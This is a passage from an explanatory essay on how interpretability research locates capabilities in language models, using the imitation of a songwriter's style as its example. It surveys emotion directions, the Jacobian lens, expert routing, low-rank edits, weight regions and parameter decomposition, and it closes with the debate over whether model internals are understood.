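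The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An experienced researcher can sometimes spot the main steps of a graph within ten minutes, but usually needs one to two hours to form an overall picture. Testing that picture can take longer. Before any of this work can start, the replacement model has to be trained, which is expensive.

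### Emotion as an attribute of a whole text

The model chooses a rhyme at one point in a poem, but a musician's style affects every line, and emotion is more like style in this respect. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model. They used average activations instead of attribution graphs.

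The researchers chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. For each story, they averaged the residual stream from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The direction for an emotion is the average over its stories minus the average over all emotions. Because the topics were the same for every emotion, subject matter should mostly cancel out. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

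To check that the directions reflect meaning rather than particular words, the researchers varied only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain. The activations changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

They then tested whether the directions affect behaviour. The model chose between 64 activities, two at a time, in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read half of the activities raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a model that had been indifferent between two activities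 would then choose the one with the added direction about 77 per cent of the time for "blissful" and 15 per cent for "hostile".

The researchers tried 35 emotions in this way. The better an emotion's activation predicted the model's preferences, the more steering with that emotion tended to change them (a correlation of 0.85). As with MusicGen's genres, steering doesn't show which neurons or heads normally produce the directions. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a comment from Stanford's Luo Lab, points out that researchers can inspect every component of such a model, but the principles by which they work together remain unclear.

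The directions track the emotion relevant to the text at the current token. They don't by themselves keep a lasting record of what any character feels, but the model can recover this by attending to earlier tokens. A model imitating Dylan might likewise work out the style afresh at each token from the request and the lines already written, so there may be no fixed setting to find. That would fit the changing genre directions in YuE2.

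Researchers could apply the same procedure to songwriters by having a model write songs on 100 subjects in the style of each of 171 writers. The resulting directions would reflect how the model represents each writer, which might be a caricature. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the Dylan direction also responds to songs that Dylan wrote.

### The words a model is ready to say

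Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a different kind of representation: concepts that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer at the same position and all later ones. If *h* is the stream at layer *ℓ* and position *t*, the lens for that layer is

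*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, *t*′)/∂*h*(layer *ℓ*, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Averaging over positions in 1,000 prompts removes most of what is specific to a single text. Multiplying an activation by *J*_ℓ and converting the result into token scores in the usual way gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Each word in the vocabulary also gets its own direction, so researchers can swap one word for another inside the model.

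For a prompt about how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these replacements produced the intended answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

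Rhyming works similarly. After a line ending in "night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model ended that line with "coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" produced "morning light", so the change also affected the word before the rhyme. This is a single example from the same company and some of the same researchers, but it supports the earlier rhyme study with a different method and a newer model.

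The word directions never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, the researchers took concept representations they had obtained without the lens and split each into a part made of a few word directions and a remainder.

| Test in Sonnet 4.5 | Exchanging word directions | Exchanging only the part made of word directions | Exchanging only the remainder |
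|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has chosen (target among the five likeliest words) | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Two-step questions (target answer ranked first) | 60% | 61% | 28% |

When the researchers prevented the remainder from changing the word directions in later layers, its success on two-step questions fell from 28 to 6 per cent. The small part therefore seems to produce most of the effect in these tasks.

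Writing in a given style may work differently. The researchers gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish and replaced the name of the language with another throughout the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

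A similar test with line lengths is relevant to metre. When the model was asked how long a text's lines were, the lens showed numbers in the forties, and replacing them with numbers in the sixties changed the answer. When the model continued the text with lines of the right length, the lens showed no numbers, and the same replacement did not affect where the lines broke. The model must have used information about length in both tasks, but only the first depended on the word directions for numbers.

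By analogy, swapping "Dylan" for "Porter" might change what a model answers when asked whose style a song is in, but not how it continues the song. The effect might be different when the model is asked for a new song, where it has no earlier lines to continue and must get the style from the name. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test either case. Their basic lens also covers only single-token concepts, which excludes many names, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

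Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects invited responses from outside experts. One is *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists whose theory of human consciousness inspired much of the study. They had several rounds of discussion with an Anthropic researcher, and the study changed partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, a blog post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. This indicates that others can use the lens, but it can't confirm the success rates.

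### From one prompt to a capability

An attribution graph explains how a model produces one token after one prompt, and the model may produce the same token in different ways after other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features became more specific as the replacement model grew. A diagram that groups these features into a box labelled "say during" would look the same for every prompt, even though the features in the box would differ.

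Overlap was greater when Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so a feature that is active on every prompt may matter for only some of them.

Addition is the closest the two studies come to explaining a whole capability. For sums such as 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one set of features to estimate the total and another to find its last digit. The researchers had mislabelled many features when they looked only at examples from ordinary text, but they could check what each feature does on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical observations and in citations, where it helps predict the year of a journal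 volume. Researchers have not yet explained how the model recognizes that such texts call for addition.

An account of how a model imitates musicians would have to rely on a sample, because nobody can list every possible song in every musician's style. A modest sample might cover 50 songwriters, 20 subjects and 5 forms, such as ballads and blues, which makes 5,000 songs. Explaining one token in each song, at an hour and a half per graph, would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work. If songs were as hard to trace as the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, only about 1,250 of the graphs would be satisfactory. Explaining every token, at 300 tokens per song, would take over a thousand years. Automation could greatly reduce these figures, and many tokens have little to do with style, but someone would still have to establish which tokens can be left out.

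A smaller sample can support only a weaker conclusion. If a mechanism operates in all of 20 randomly chosen Dylan songs, it could still be absent from up to about 14 per cent of the others, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. This calculation doesn't apply if the researchers picked the songs because their graphs were clear. The sample would also need to include songs from different periods of Dylan's career, songs by other writers on the same subjects, and songs requested without an artist's name. Otherwise the mechanism might be one the model uses for protest songs, or for songs in general.

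Gurnee and colleagues used a more practical test on simpler concepts. They exchanged "France" for "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and made similar exchanges with other countries, months, animals and numbers. The intended answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. The method worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. To test imitation, a researcher could find a representation of Dylan in one set of songs and exchange it for the corresponding representation of Cole Porter in songs on other subjects and in other forms. The researcher could then count how often listeners recognize Porter and compare that count with the result of a random exchange. This would give a success rate for the capability, which a collection of hand-picked graphs can't provide.

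## Where a capability is stored in the weights

Activation patching, steering and attribution graphs all deal with activations, which the network discards once a song is finished. Whatever a model retains about Dylan between songs must be in its weights. In some models, the designers divided most of the weights into separate blocks called experts, which are an obvious place to look. If one expert handled folk songs, it would be a module much like the rhyme routine in a hand-written program.

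### How a router chooses experts

Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 52 billion of them for each token, about 5 per cent, according to Mistral (2026). It is a mixture of experts. In such a model, a layer has many small feed-forward blocks instead of one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The router is usually a matrix *P* with one row per expert. It multiplies *P* by the list of numbers *h* at the token's position to get one score per expert,

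*s* = *Ph*.

It keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into shares *g*ᵢ, which usually add up to 1. The layer's output is

*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*h*) + …,

where *E*ᵢ(*h*) is the output of expert *i* and the sum includes only the chosen experts. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and *k* is 2, the softmax function gives the first two shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do no work.

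Mistral Small 4 has 128 experts and uses 4 per token, which allows about 10.7 million combinations in a single layer. The router selects experts again for every token in every layer. In a model with 30 such layers, a song of 300 tokens would involve 9,000 selections, so no single expert produces the song.

Training sets the router's weights along with all the others, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts. Engineers often add a load-balancing term to the loss that penalizes uneven use of the experts. Researchers disagree about whether the experts still come to specialize by subject.

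### What the experts specialize in

Some experts are used more for one language than another. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares each expert's average share of the routing on Hebrew and English text. The shares differed by more than 0.1 in relative terms for 56.2 per cent of experts in a Qwen model, but for only about a quarter in a Nemotron model. Because this threshold is low, an expert used more for Hebrew may still process a great deal of English.

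Other experts seem to specialize in types of token. *Self-Routing* (2026), which tests an unusual router design, lists the 20 tokens that each expert received most often in about 4.5 million positions of web text. From the middle layers onwards, the lists centre on punctuation, function words, numbers and fragments of words. But these tokens are common in any text, so a top-20 list would probably miss an expert's preference for a rarer subject.

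Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialize in narrow tasks. For every expert in 14 layers of three models, they collected the 20 passages in which it added most to the residual stream at some token, and had Gemini 3 Flash describe what the expert does. They tested each description by having Gemini use it to distinguish new passages in which the expert was active from passages in which other experts were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1. One expert completes chemical names, another closes brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), a third continues lists of Iranian provinces and counties, and a fourth completes abbreviations from the rules of role-playing games. An expert for folk lyrics would therefore not be surprising, though these descriptions cover only what an expert does when it is most active.

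To test the descriptions, Herbst and colleagues chose 30 experts in OLMoE, a small open model, and had Gemini write 20 new examples for each. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", an expert for set phrases should act on the second "the" and make "room" more likely. Usually the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the target word. On examples written for other experts, the router did not select it in 80 per cent of cases, though OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so an expert chosen at random would go unselected 87.5 per cent of the time. The test does show that the descriptions help predict when the router will select an expert, but the researchers didn't switch any expert off to see whether the model depended on it.

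They also grouped the vocabulary into clusters, from 10 broad ones to 5,000 narrow ones, and measured how far the words that each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with narrow clusters, which they take as evidence that the experts perform narrow tasks. The individual descriptions are better evidence, because merging clusters can never increase this measure, so narrow clusters would tend to give larger values whatever the experts do.

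A model may rely mainly on the same few experts for every subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions from nine fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. In each layer, they looked for experts that ranked near the top in nearly every field. These "standing committees" had two to five members but received up to 70.5 per cent of the router's total weight. *MoE Lens* (2026) reports some specialization by subject but also finds that a small set of experts accounts for most of a model's predictions.

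The question format could explain part of this overlap, because Wang, Xu and colleagues normally recorded the routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end the same way whatever their subject. They also ran a supplementary analysis on ordinary web text. When they blocked the committee in a single layer of one model, the share of correct answers fell from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, depending on the layer, and the model often gave no answer. They acknowledge that they didn't compare this with blocking other experts that the router uses just as often. The committee may be important for all tasks, like the "universal" attention heads in Llama, or the model may work badly whenever any of its busiest experts are blocked.

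### Why similar tokens go to the same experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain specialization by the arithmetic of the router. Because the scores are weighted sums, two tokens with activations *h*₁ and *h*₂ get scores that satisfy

‖*Ph*₁ − *Ph*₂‖ ≤ ‖*P*‖ ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖,

where ‖*P*‖ is the most that *P* can stretch any list of length 1. Tokens with similar activations therefore get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts. The reverse doesn't hold, because *P* can ignore a difference between two tokens. Each row of *P* does the same arithmetic as a linear probe, so the router can respond to Dylan's style only if earlier layers have already represented it in a form that a weighted sum can read.

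This account shifts the question from what an expert is for to what the activations represent, which is no easier to answer. The researchers ran solutions to 30 competition problems, written by 60 language models, through three mixture-of-experts models and compared the sets of experts that handled 80 per cent of the tokens. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60 per cent of these experts, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by one model. The model that wrote a solution evidently affected the routing about as much as the problem did. This gives some hope of finding a writer's style in the routing, although two models' solutions may also differ in reasoning or length.

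A prompt's routing may also reveal little about the routing of the answer. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts in the deeper layers, but the routing diverged from the passage's as the model wrote its answer. Recording the routing only for the prompt "write a song in the style of Bob Dylan" could therefore miss the experts that matter while the model writes the song.

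### Specialized neurons inside mixed experts

An expert contains many neurons, so it can serve several subjects without every neuron doing so. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored each neuron by how much it adds to the output on texts from one domain. If *p* is the share of the neuron's expert at a token, *a* the neuron's activation and *u* its list of outgoing weights, the score is

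*I* = √(Σ (*pa*)²) ‖*u*‖,

where the sum runs over all tokens. They used chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and kept the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer.

Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. For the same kind of content, multiple-choice questions and texts for open-ended generation shared only about 35 per cent of their neurons on average, compared with more than 60 per cent for two samples in the same format. Many of the "medicine" neurons found with multiple-choice questions could therefore have been selected because of the questions' format.

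Many of the neurons were selected for only one domain, and these were concentrated in a minority of the experts. For a typical domain, 13 to 23 per cent of the experts contained 66 to 83 per cent of the neurons unique to it, and the router sent those experts a larger share of that domain's tokens than of other domains' tokens. This partly reconciles the conflicting reports, because an expert can specialise to some degree in medicine and still contain neurons for code and Chinese.

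The score partly builds in the relationship with routing, because a neuron counts for more if the router often selects its expert. Zhou and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each score by how often the router used the expert. The typical correlation between an expert's concentration of domain neurons and its routing preference then fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38. An association remains, but it is modest, and it concerns subjects as different as medicine and code. The separation between Dylan and Leonard Cohen is probably much smaller.

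### Low-rank edits that remove a capability

Capabilities might follow other lines than the boundaries between components. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, assume that a capability is spread over many weight matrices and look for a simple change to those matrices that removes it. They replace a matrix *W* by

*W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*,

where *A* has *r* rows, *B* has *r* columns and *α* sets the scale of the change. The number *r* limits the rank of the change, and the researchers usually set it to 2.

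A change of rank 1 is the product of two lists. If *B* is a column with the entries 1, 2 and −1 and *A* is a row with the entries 3, 1 and 2, then *BA* is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| −3 | −1 | −2 |

The six numbers in (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, −1) describe a change to all nine weights of a 3-by-3 matrix. The change takes the dot product of the input with (3, 1, 2), multiplies (1, 2, −1) by the result, and adds that to the output. If the input is at right angles to (3, 1, 2), the dot product is zero and the output stays the same. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, a change of rank 2 takes only 8,192 numbers to describe but can alter all 4.2 million weights.

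A low-rank change is therefore simple, but not necessarily confined to one place in the weights. Similarly, raising every price in a shop by 5 per cent is a simple change that affects the whole shop.

Fu and colleagues trained *A* and *B* on pairs of right and wrong answers to reduce

log *p*(right answer) − log *p*(wrong answer),

with a penalty on anything the change adds when the model reads ordinary text. Other penalties keep the matrices small and most of their entries near zero. In the main test, on Llama 3.2 1B, they altered only the ten most important components for each task. Accuracy fell by 20 points on translation, 28 on moral reasoning and 43 on working out which person in a sentence receives something. The average over a set of 24 tasks was 0.50 before the edits and never fell below 0.47, and the model predicted ordinary text about as well as before.

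As with edits to single facts, removing an ability by editing weights doesn't establish where it was stored. A model that gives "bonjour" and "adios" equal probability as the French for "hello" no longer chooses correctly, but the weights that connect "hello" with "bonjour" could be intact, with the edit only hiding their effect. Measuring how quickly retraining restores the ability would help show whether the edit erased the connection or hid it.

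The evidence that capabilities are simple enough for rank 2 is also weak. Removal was often less effective at ranks 4 and 8, which Fu and colleagues interpret as support for low-dimensional capabilities. But every change possible at rank 2 is also possible at ranks 4 and 8, so the difference must come from how the training went. The tests were also small, with 20 to 40 questions per task (a tenth of the examples), so each question was worth 2.5 to 5 percentage points.

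SCALPEL did better than eight other methods of finding important components. Most of those methods only find components, which the researchers then disrupted with noise, whereas SCALPEL trained the change. The comparison therefore shows that a trained edit is more selective than noise, but not that the other methods identified the wrong components.

The size of the trained changes in each layer roughly indicates where a capability is stored. Tasks that test basic language skills tended to need the largest changes in early to middle layers, reasoning tasks in middle to late layers, and creative tasks in even later layers. Imitating a songwriter draws on all three kinds of skill, so the largest changes might not be concentrated in one group of layers.

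### Compact ability regions

Other researchers claim that abilities occupy small parts of a network. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a general Qwen model with a version trained for mathematics. The researchers ran both models on the same texts and measured how much the activation of each channel differed between them. A channel is one output number of a weight matrix. Large differences were concentrated in a few channels, typically under 5 per cent, but these channels were spread over all layers.

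They selected the top 1 per cent for each ability, about 17,500 channels, and describe the channels for different abilities as largely separate. Their own comparison suggests that this is true mainly across languages:

| Pair of abilities | Channels in common |
|---|---|
| English mathematics and Arabic mathematics | 25.3% |
| English mathematics and Arabic science | 21.0% |
| English mathematics and English science | 67.6% |
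| Arabic mathematics and Arabic science | 80.9% |

If the channels represented mathematics, the first pair should have much more in common than the second, but the difference is only about 4 points. Most of the "mathematics" channels seem to depend on the language of the text. Using this method to find Dylan's style would require comparing his songs with other English songs. Otherwise, the channels it identified might mostly be ones that respond to English.

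Jin and colleagues also report that copying only the selected channels' weights from one model to another, then briefly fine-tuning, can restore abilities lost in earlier training. But fine-tuning changes all the weights, so the result doesn't show that the copied weights contain the whole ability.

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, looked for the individual weights behind computer programming. Setting a weight *w* to zero changes the loss *L* by about −*w* ∂*L*/∂*w*, so they used the size of this quantity, added up over texts, as the weight's importance. They took the most important weights for code, except those also among the most important for encyclopedia text.

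Researchers used ten programming languages, not including Python, to find a region of weights in Llama 3.1 8B, with a cutoff of 0.5 per cent of the weights. When they set this region to zero, the model's score on a test of Python programming fell from 62.8 per cent to zero. Removing as many other weights of similar size lowered the score only to 59.8 per cent. The region is evidently not specific to one language.

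Removing the region also harmed abilities other than programming. The model's score on school mathematics fell from 81.5 to 18.0 per cent, and its score on common-sense questions fell from 78.6 to 68.4 per cent. Mistral 7B lost less of its other abilities. Kum and colleagues describe the regions as biased towards code rather than exclusive to it. A score of zero on a programming test doesn't mean that the model has lost everything it knew about programming, because one misplaced symbol can make a program fail.

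### Does the region stay in place?

If a region of a model stores programming ability, small changes to the model shouldn't move that region. Kum and colleagues tested this with three models and seven methods for running or training models more efficiently. Three of the methods store each weight in 4 bits, and three set 30 per cent of the weights to zero. The seventh trains a low-rank change to the weights instead of training all of them. To test it, they compared two models trained from the same starting point.

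Removing the original region from each of the 21 altered models cut programming scores to zero or close to it, while removing other weights of similar size left at least 60.9 per cent of the original score. A new search in each altered model found a region that typically contained only about 60 per cent of the old one, and in one case only 22.4 per cent. Repeating the search on an unaltered model with different texts recovered at least 92.7 per cent of the region on average, so the choice of texts explains little of the change.

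It isn't very surprising that the old region still mattered, because storing weights less precisely leaves most of them close to their old values, and the two versions trained by different methods used only 500 examples. The low overlap is more interesting. Two substantially different lists of weights could each be used to eliminate the ability to program, much as two searches found different lists of five attention heads for rhyming, so neither list can be called the place where that ability is stored.

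In 20 of the 21 models, removing the weights common to both regions did more damage than removing the weights found in only one. This held even in most of the cases where the common part was the smallest. But removing the common weights alone brought the score to zero in only 4 models. The regions may have a core that matters most for programming, and many other weights of similar importance that enter or leave the region when the model changes slightly.

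### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Removing a region shows what depends on it but leaves the rest of the network unexplained. Parameter decomposition is instead an attempt to write all of a network's weights as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. A sparse autoencoder does roughly the same thing with activations.

A two-by-two matrix shows why the choice of parts depends on the inputs. Suppose the matrix doubles both of its inputs, so its rows are (2, 0) and (0, 2). One split has a part that doubles the first input and a part that doubles the second. Another has a part with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and a part with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs add up to the original matrix.

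Suppose that Dylan songs always produce the input (1, 1) and Bach chorales the input (1, −1). Both parts of the first split are active for every song. In the second split, the first part turns (1, 1) into (2, 2) and (1, −1) into (0, 0), while the second part gives zero for Dylan and a nonzero output for Bach. Each style therefore activates only one part, even though each part involves all four weights. A researcher who examined the weights one at a time would miss this division.

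Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turned this idea into a training objective. They write each weight matrix as a sum of parts of rank 1,

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …,

and train a small function to estimate how necessary each part is for a given input, from *g* = 0 (unnecessary) to *g* = 1 (essential). They then multiply each part by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

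where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential part always keeps its full strength, while an unnecessary part can have any strength from zero to full. The training has three aims: the parts should add up to the original weights, the network's output should stay the same despite the random changes, and the values of *g* should be as small as possible. A part counts as unnecessary only if weakening it by any amount, alongside the other unnecessary parts, leaves the output intact. This is a stricter test than switching off one part at a time, which can miss parts that substitute for each other.

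Bushnaq and colleagues call an earlier version of the method impractical because it needed so much computation and was so sensitive to its settings. Their version is more robust, but they demonstrated it on small artificial networks for which they knew the right answer. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs (2025) applied the newer version to the smallest GPT-2 model and found parts related to golf and basketball. That model has about 124 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has more than 3,000 times as many. A capability that spans several layers would consist of many such parts, and someone would still have to work out which belong together.

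### Tracing a song back to the training data

A musician may care more about whether a model learned from their recordings than about which weights it used. *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025) studies this question in a text-to-music model. The direct way to measure a recording's influence would be to retrain the model without it, but doing this for every recording would take far too much computation.

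They used a shortcut that works backwards from the generated song. They adjust the model's weights so that it becomes worse at producing that song, while trying to preserve everything else, and then test the adjusted model on the training recordings. If *θ* stands for the original weights and *θ*′ for the adjusted ones, the influence of recording *i* is

loss on recording *i* with *θ*′ − loss on recording *i* with *θ*.

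The recordings with the largest increases are the ones that the method credits with the song.

The shortcut assumes that forgetting the song damages the same weights that the influential recordings shaped. This is plausible but hard to verify, because the loss on a recording can also increase when the recording merely resembles the song. If two recordings have the same drum pattern, the method might credit both, even if the model would have learned the pattern from either one. Choi and colleagues checked whether the method gives consistent results and compared its rankings with those of similarity-based methods. They conclude that it can work for large music models, though only retraining could confirm that a particular recording influenced the model.

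Even a perfect attribution method would identify training songs, not weights. A generated song could depend heavily on *Highway 61 Revisited* even if no part of the model contained that album.

### Training a network to have modules

Ordinary training does not encourage a network to keep capabilities separate, but engineers can change it so that it does. Even routine design choices make some difference. Herbst and colleagues searched 12 models for neurons that could each identify one of 58 concepts alone. They found such neurons more often in mixture-of-experts models than in ordinary models, and most often in those that use a small fraction of their experts for each token.

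Part of that advantage comes from the test's design. It used the best neuron from any expert in any layer, which often gave mixtures of experts more neurons to choose from, and it tested each expert only on tokens that the router had already sent there. But OLMoE, a mixture of experts, also beat an ordinary model with about the same total number of parameters, which supports the view that sparse routing itself helps. Companies already use sparse routing to save computation, so they get this bit of modularity at no extra expense.

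Load balancing can prevent experts from specializing by topic. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick discuss a finding by Qiu and colleagues that this happened when the load was balanced within small batches of text. If a batch contains only song lyrics, the router has to spread them evenly over the experts, so no expert can specialize in them. Balancing over a large, varied batch lets an expert specialize in lyrics as long as other experts receive the other texts.

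OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers go further by forcing most weights to zero, which is how its researchers obtained the tiny circuit for closing quotation marks. This makes a model less capable for its size. Larger sparse models offer a better tradeoff between capability and interpretability, but the researchers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The method is therefore suitable for studying small models but not for building a competitive one.

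Gradient routing leaves the weights dense and controls which texts can change them. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), who proposed it in *Gradient Routing*, modify the usual training step to

*w* − *η* *m*(*x*) ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *m*(*x*) is a number that the researchers choose for each weight and each kind of text *x*. If it is 1, the text changes the weight as usual, and if it is 0, the text can't change it. To give Dylan a module, one could reserve a block of neurons and let his songs change only that block. Deleting the block after training should then remove much of what the songs had taught the model.

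Cloud and colleagues found that a capability can end up stored in the chosen block even when they label only some of the relevant texts. Their explanation is that once the block has learned to predict such texts, an unlabelled example produces less error for the other weights to correct. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed the method further and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and knowledge of one language from a bilingual model. When some labels were wrong, removing the target knowledge this way damaged other knowledge less than leaving the labelled texts out of the training data did.

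They also tested whether the knowledge was gone by retraining the model to restore it. This took seven times as many steps as it did after a common method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. Relearning speed is better evidence about storage than a drop in accuracy, because knowledge that an edit has only hidden should return quickly.

Reserving weights for one subject still makes them less useful for everything else, and texts on that subject can't improve the shared weights. For a musician, it would also be hard to decide what belongs in the reserved block. Dylan's songs teach a model about English, rhyme and the blues as well as about Dylan, and many later songwriters imitated him. Unless training on their songs also updated only the block, the rest of the model would learn much of his style from them.

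## How far it is true that the internal principles are not understood

Researchers can trace a rhyme, steer a genre and delete much of a capability, yet many of them still say that nobody understands how large models work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this claim to the US Senate in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he wrote that deep learning systems perform well once trained, but that "their internal principles of operation remain a mystery". He called them black boxes, explaining that people can examine the internals but mostly can't make sense of them. In his spoken statement, *AI Regulation* (2023), he contrasted them with systems from earlier decades, whose workings their designers understood.

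Russell's wording varies in strength. In his July testimony, "a mystery" describes the present, but "largely impossible to understand" sounds like a prediction. That December, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told another Senate forum that there was "no understanding" of the principles inside language models, which rules out even partial results. He is more careful in a footnote to the July testimony, where he mentions hundreds of papers on the subject and compares interpretability to neuroscience, but with more experimental tools.

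A fairer claim is that, to a first approximation, nobody understands these principles. Like the statement that the Earth is a sphere, this can be wrong in places and still be accurate enough for most purposes. Refuting it would take an explanation of most of what a model does, not just of a few circuits.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a similar claim in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), writing that outsiders are right to be concerned that developers don't understand their own creations. He qualified this by saying that when a model summarizes a document, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words over others. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that none of the AI companies dispute that they don't know exactly how their models work. Amodei's admission carries some weight because he heads one of these companies, but he was also arguing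 for more work in a field in which his company invests heavily.

### What researchers know and what they don't

Developers know the architecture they chose and every arithmetic operation the computer carries out. They also know the training objective and the formula that adjusts the weights. Chance affects the starting weights and the order of the texts, but the formula determines each adjustment, so Russell's description of training as small random adjustments understates what developers know. They also know regularities of scale, such as how the average loss falls as models grow. Developers cannot tell from any of this what procedure the trained weights carry out when a model writes a verse.

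Amodei compares a model to a plant on a trellis, where the gardener chooses the species, water and light, but not the exact shape. Amodei also lists snowflakes and economies as things people understand "at the level of principles but not in detail". This does not contradict Russell, because Amodei uses "principles" to mean the conditions under which a system develops, while Russell uses it to mean how the finished system operates.

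In 2026, the blogger kripken described the gap using three levels of analysis proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. The top level is the task a system performs, the bottom level is its physical or mathematical construction, and the middle level is the algorithm, the steps it follows to perform the task. A chess program's task is to choose good moves, its construction is code running on a processor, and its algorithm might be to look three moves ahead. An opponent who knew the algorithm could prepare a threat that takes four moves, but one who knew only the task or the construction would have no reason to try this.

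A model that rhymes might recall pairs of words that are often rhymed in its training text, or it might work out how each word sounds. Both algorithms would rhyme "night" with "light", but only the second would reliably find a rhyme for an invented surname. A songwriter who knew which one the model uses would therefore know when to trust it.

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel argue in a 2026 preprint, which kripken quotes at length, that people do understand neural networks, because they designed and built them. Each neuron does essentially the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and they ask why understanding one neuron shouldn't amount to understanding thousands. In their view, only the data compressed inside the model remains unknown.

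The reply is that units in combination can do things that no single unit can. Suppose that *x* is 1 if a song sounds like Dylan and *y* is 1 if it sounds like Bach, and that a neuron should respond when exactly one of these is true. A neuron that responds whenever *ax* + *by* exceeds a threshold *t* can't do this. It would need *a* and *b* each to be greater than *t*, and *t* to be at least zero so that it stays off when neither style is present. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, so it responds to both styles together. Two neurons are enough:

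ReLU(*x* + *y*) − 2 ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1)

is 1 for either style alone and 0 for neither or both. Someone who understood each neuron perfectly would still have to study the combination to learn what it computes. With two neurons this takes a minute, and with millions nobody knows how to do it.

kripken also makes a theoretical point, that large enough networks can in principle carry out any algorithm. This shows how many possibilities there are, but training may find only a small part of them, as he acknowledges. He doesn't think the preprint's definition of understanding is wrong, only that scientists use others too. The dispute is a good example for Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, who want philosophers to help the field clarify its concepts.

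### Three tests of understanding

Asking what someone who understood a capability could do is one way to avoid arguing over the word "understood". Three abilities seem especially relevant: predicting the model's behaviour on new inputs, changing one behaviour without side effects, and rebuilding the behaviour from a description.

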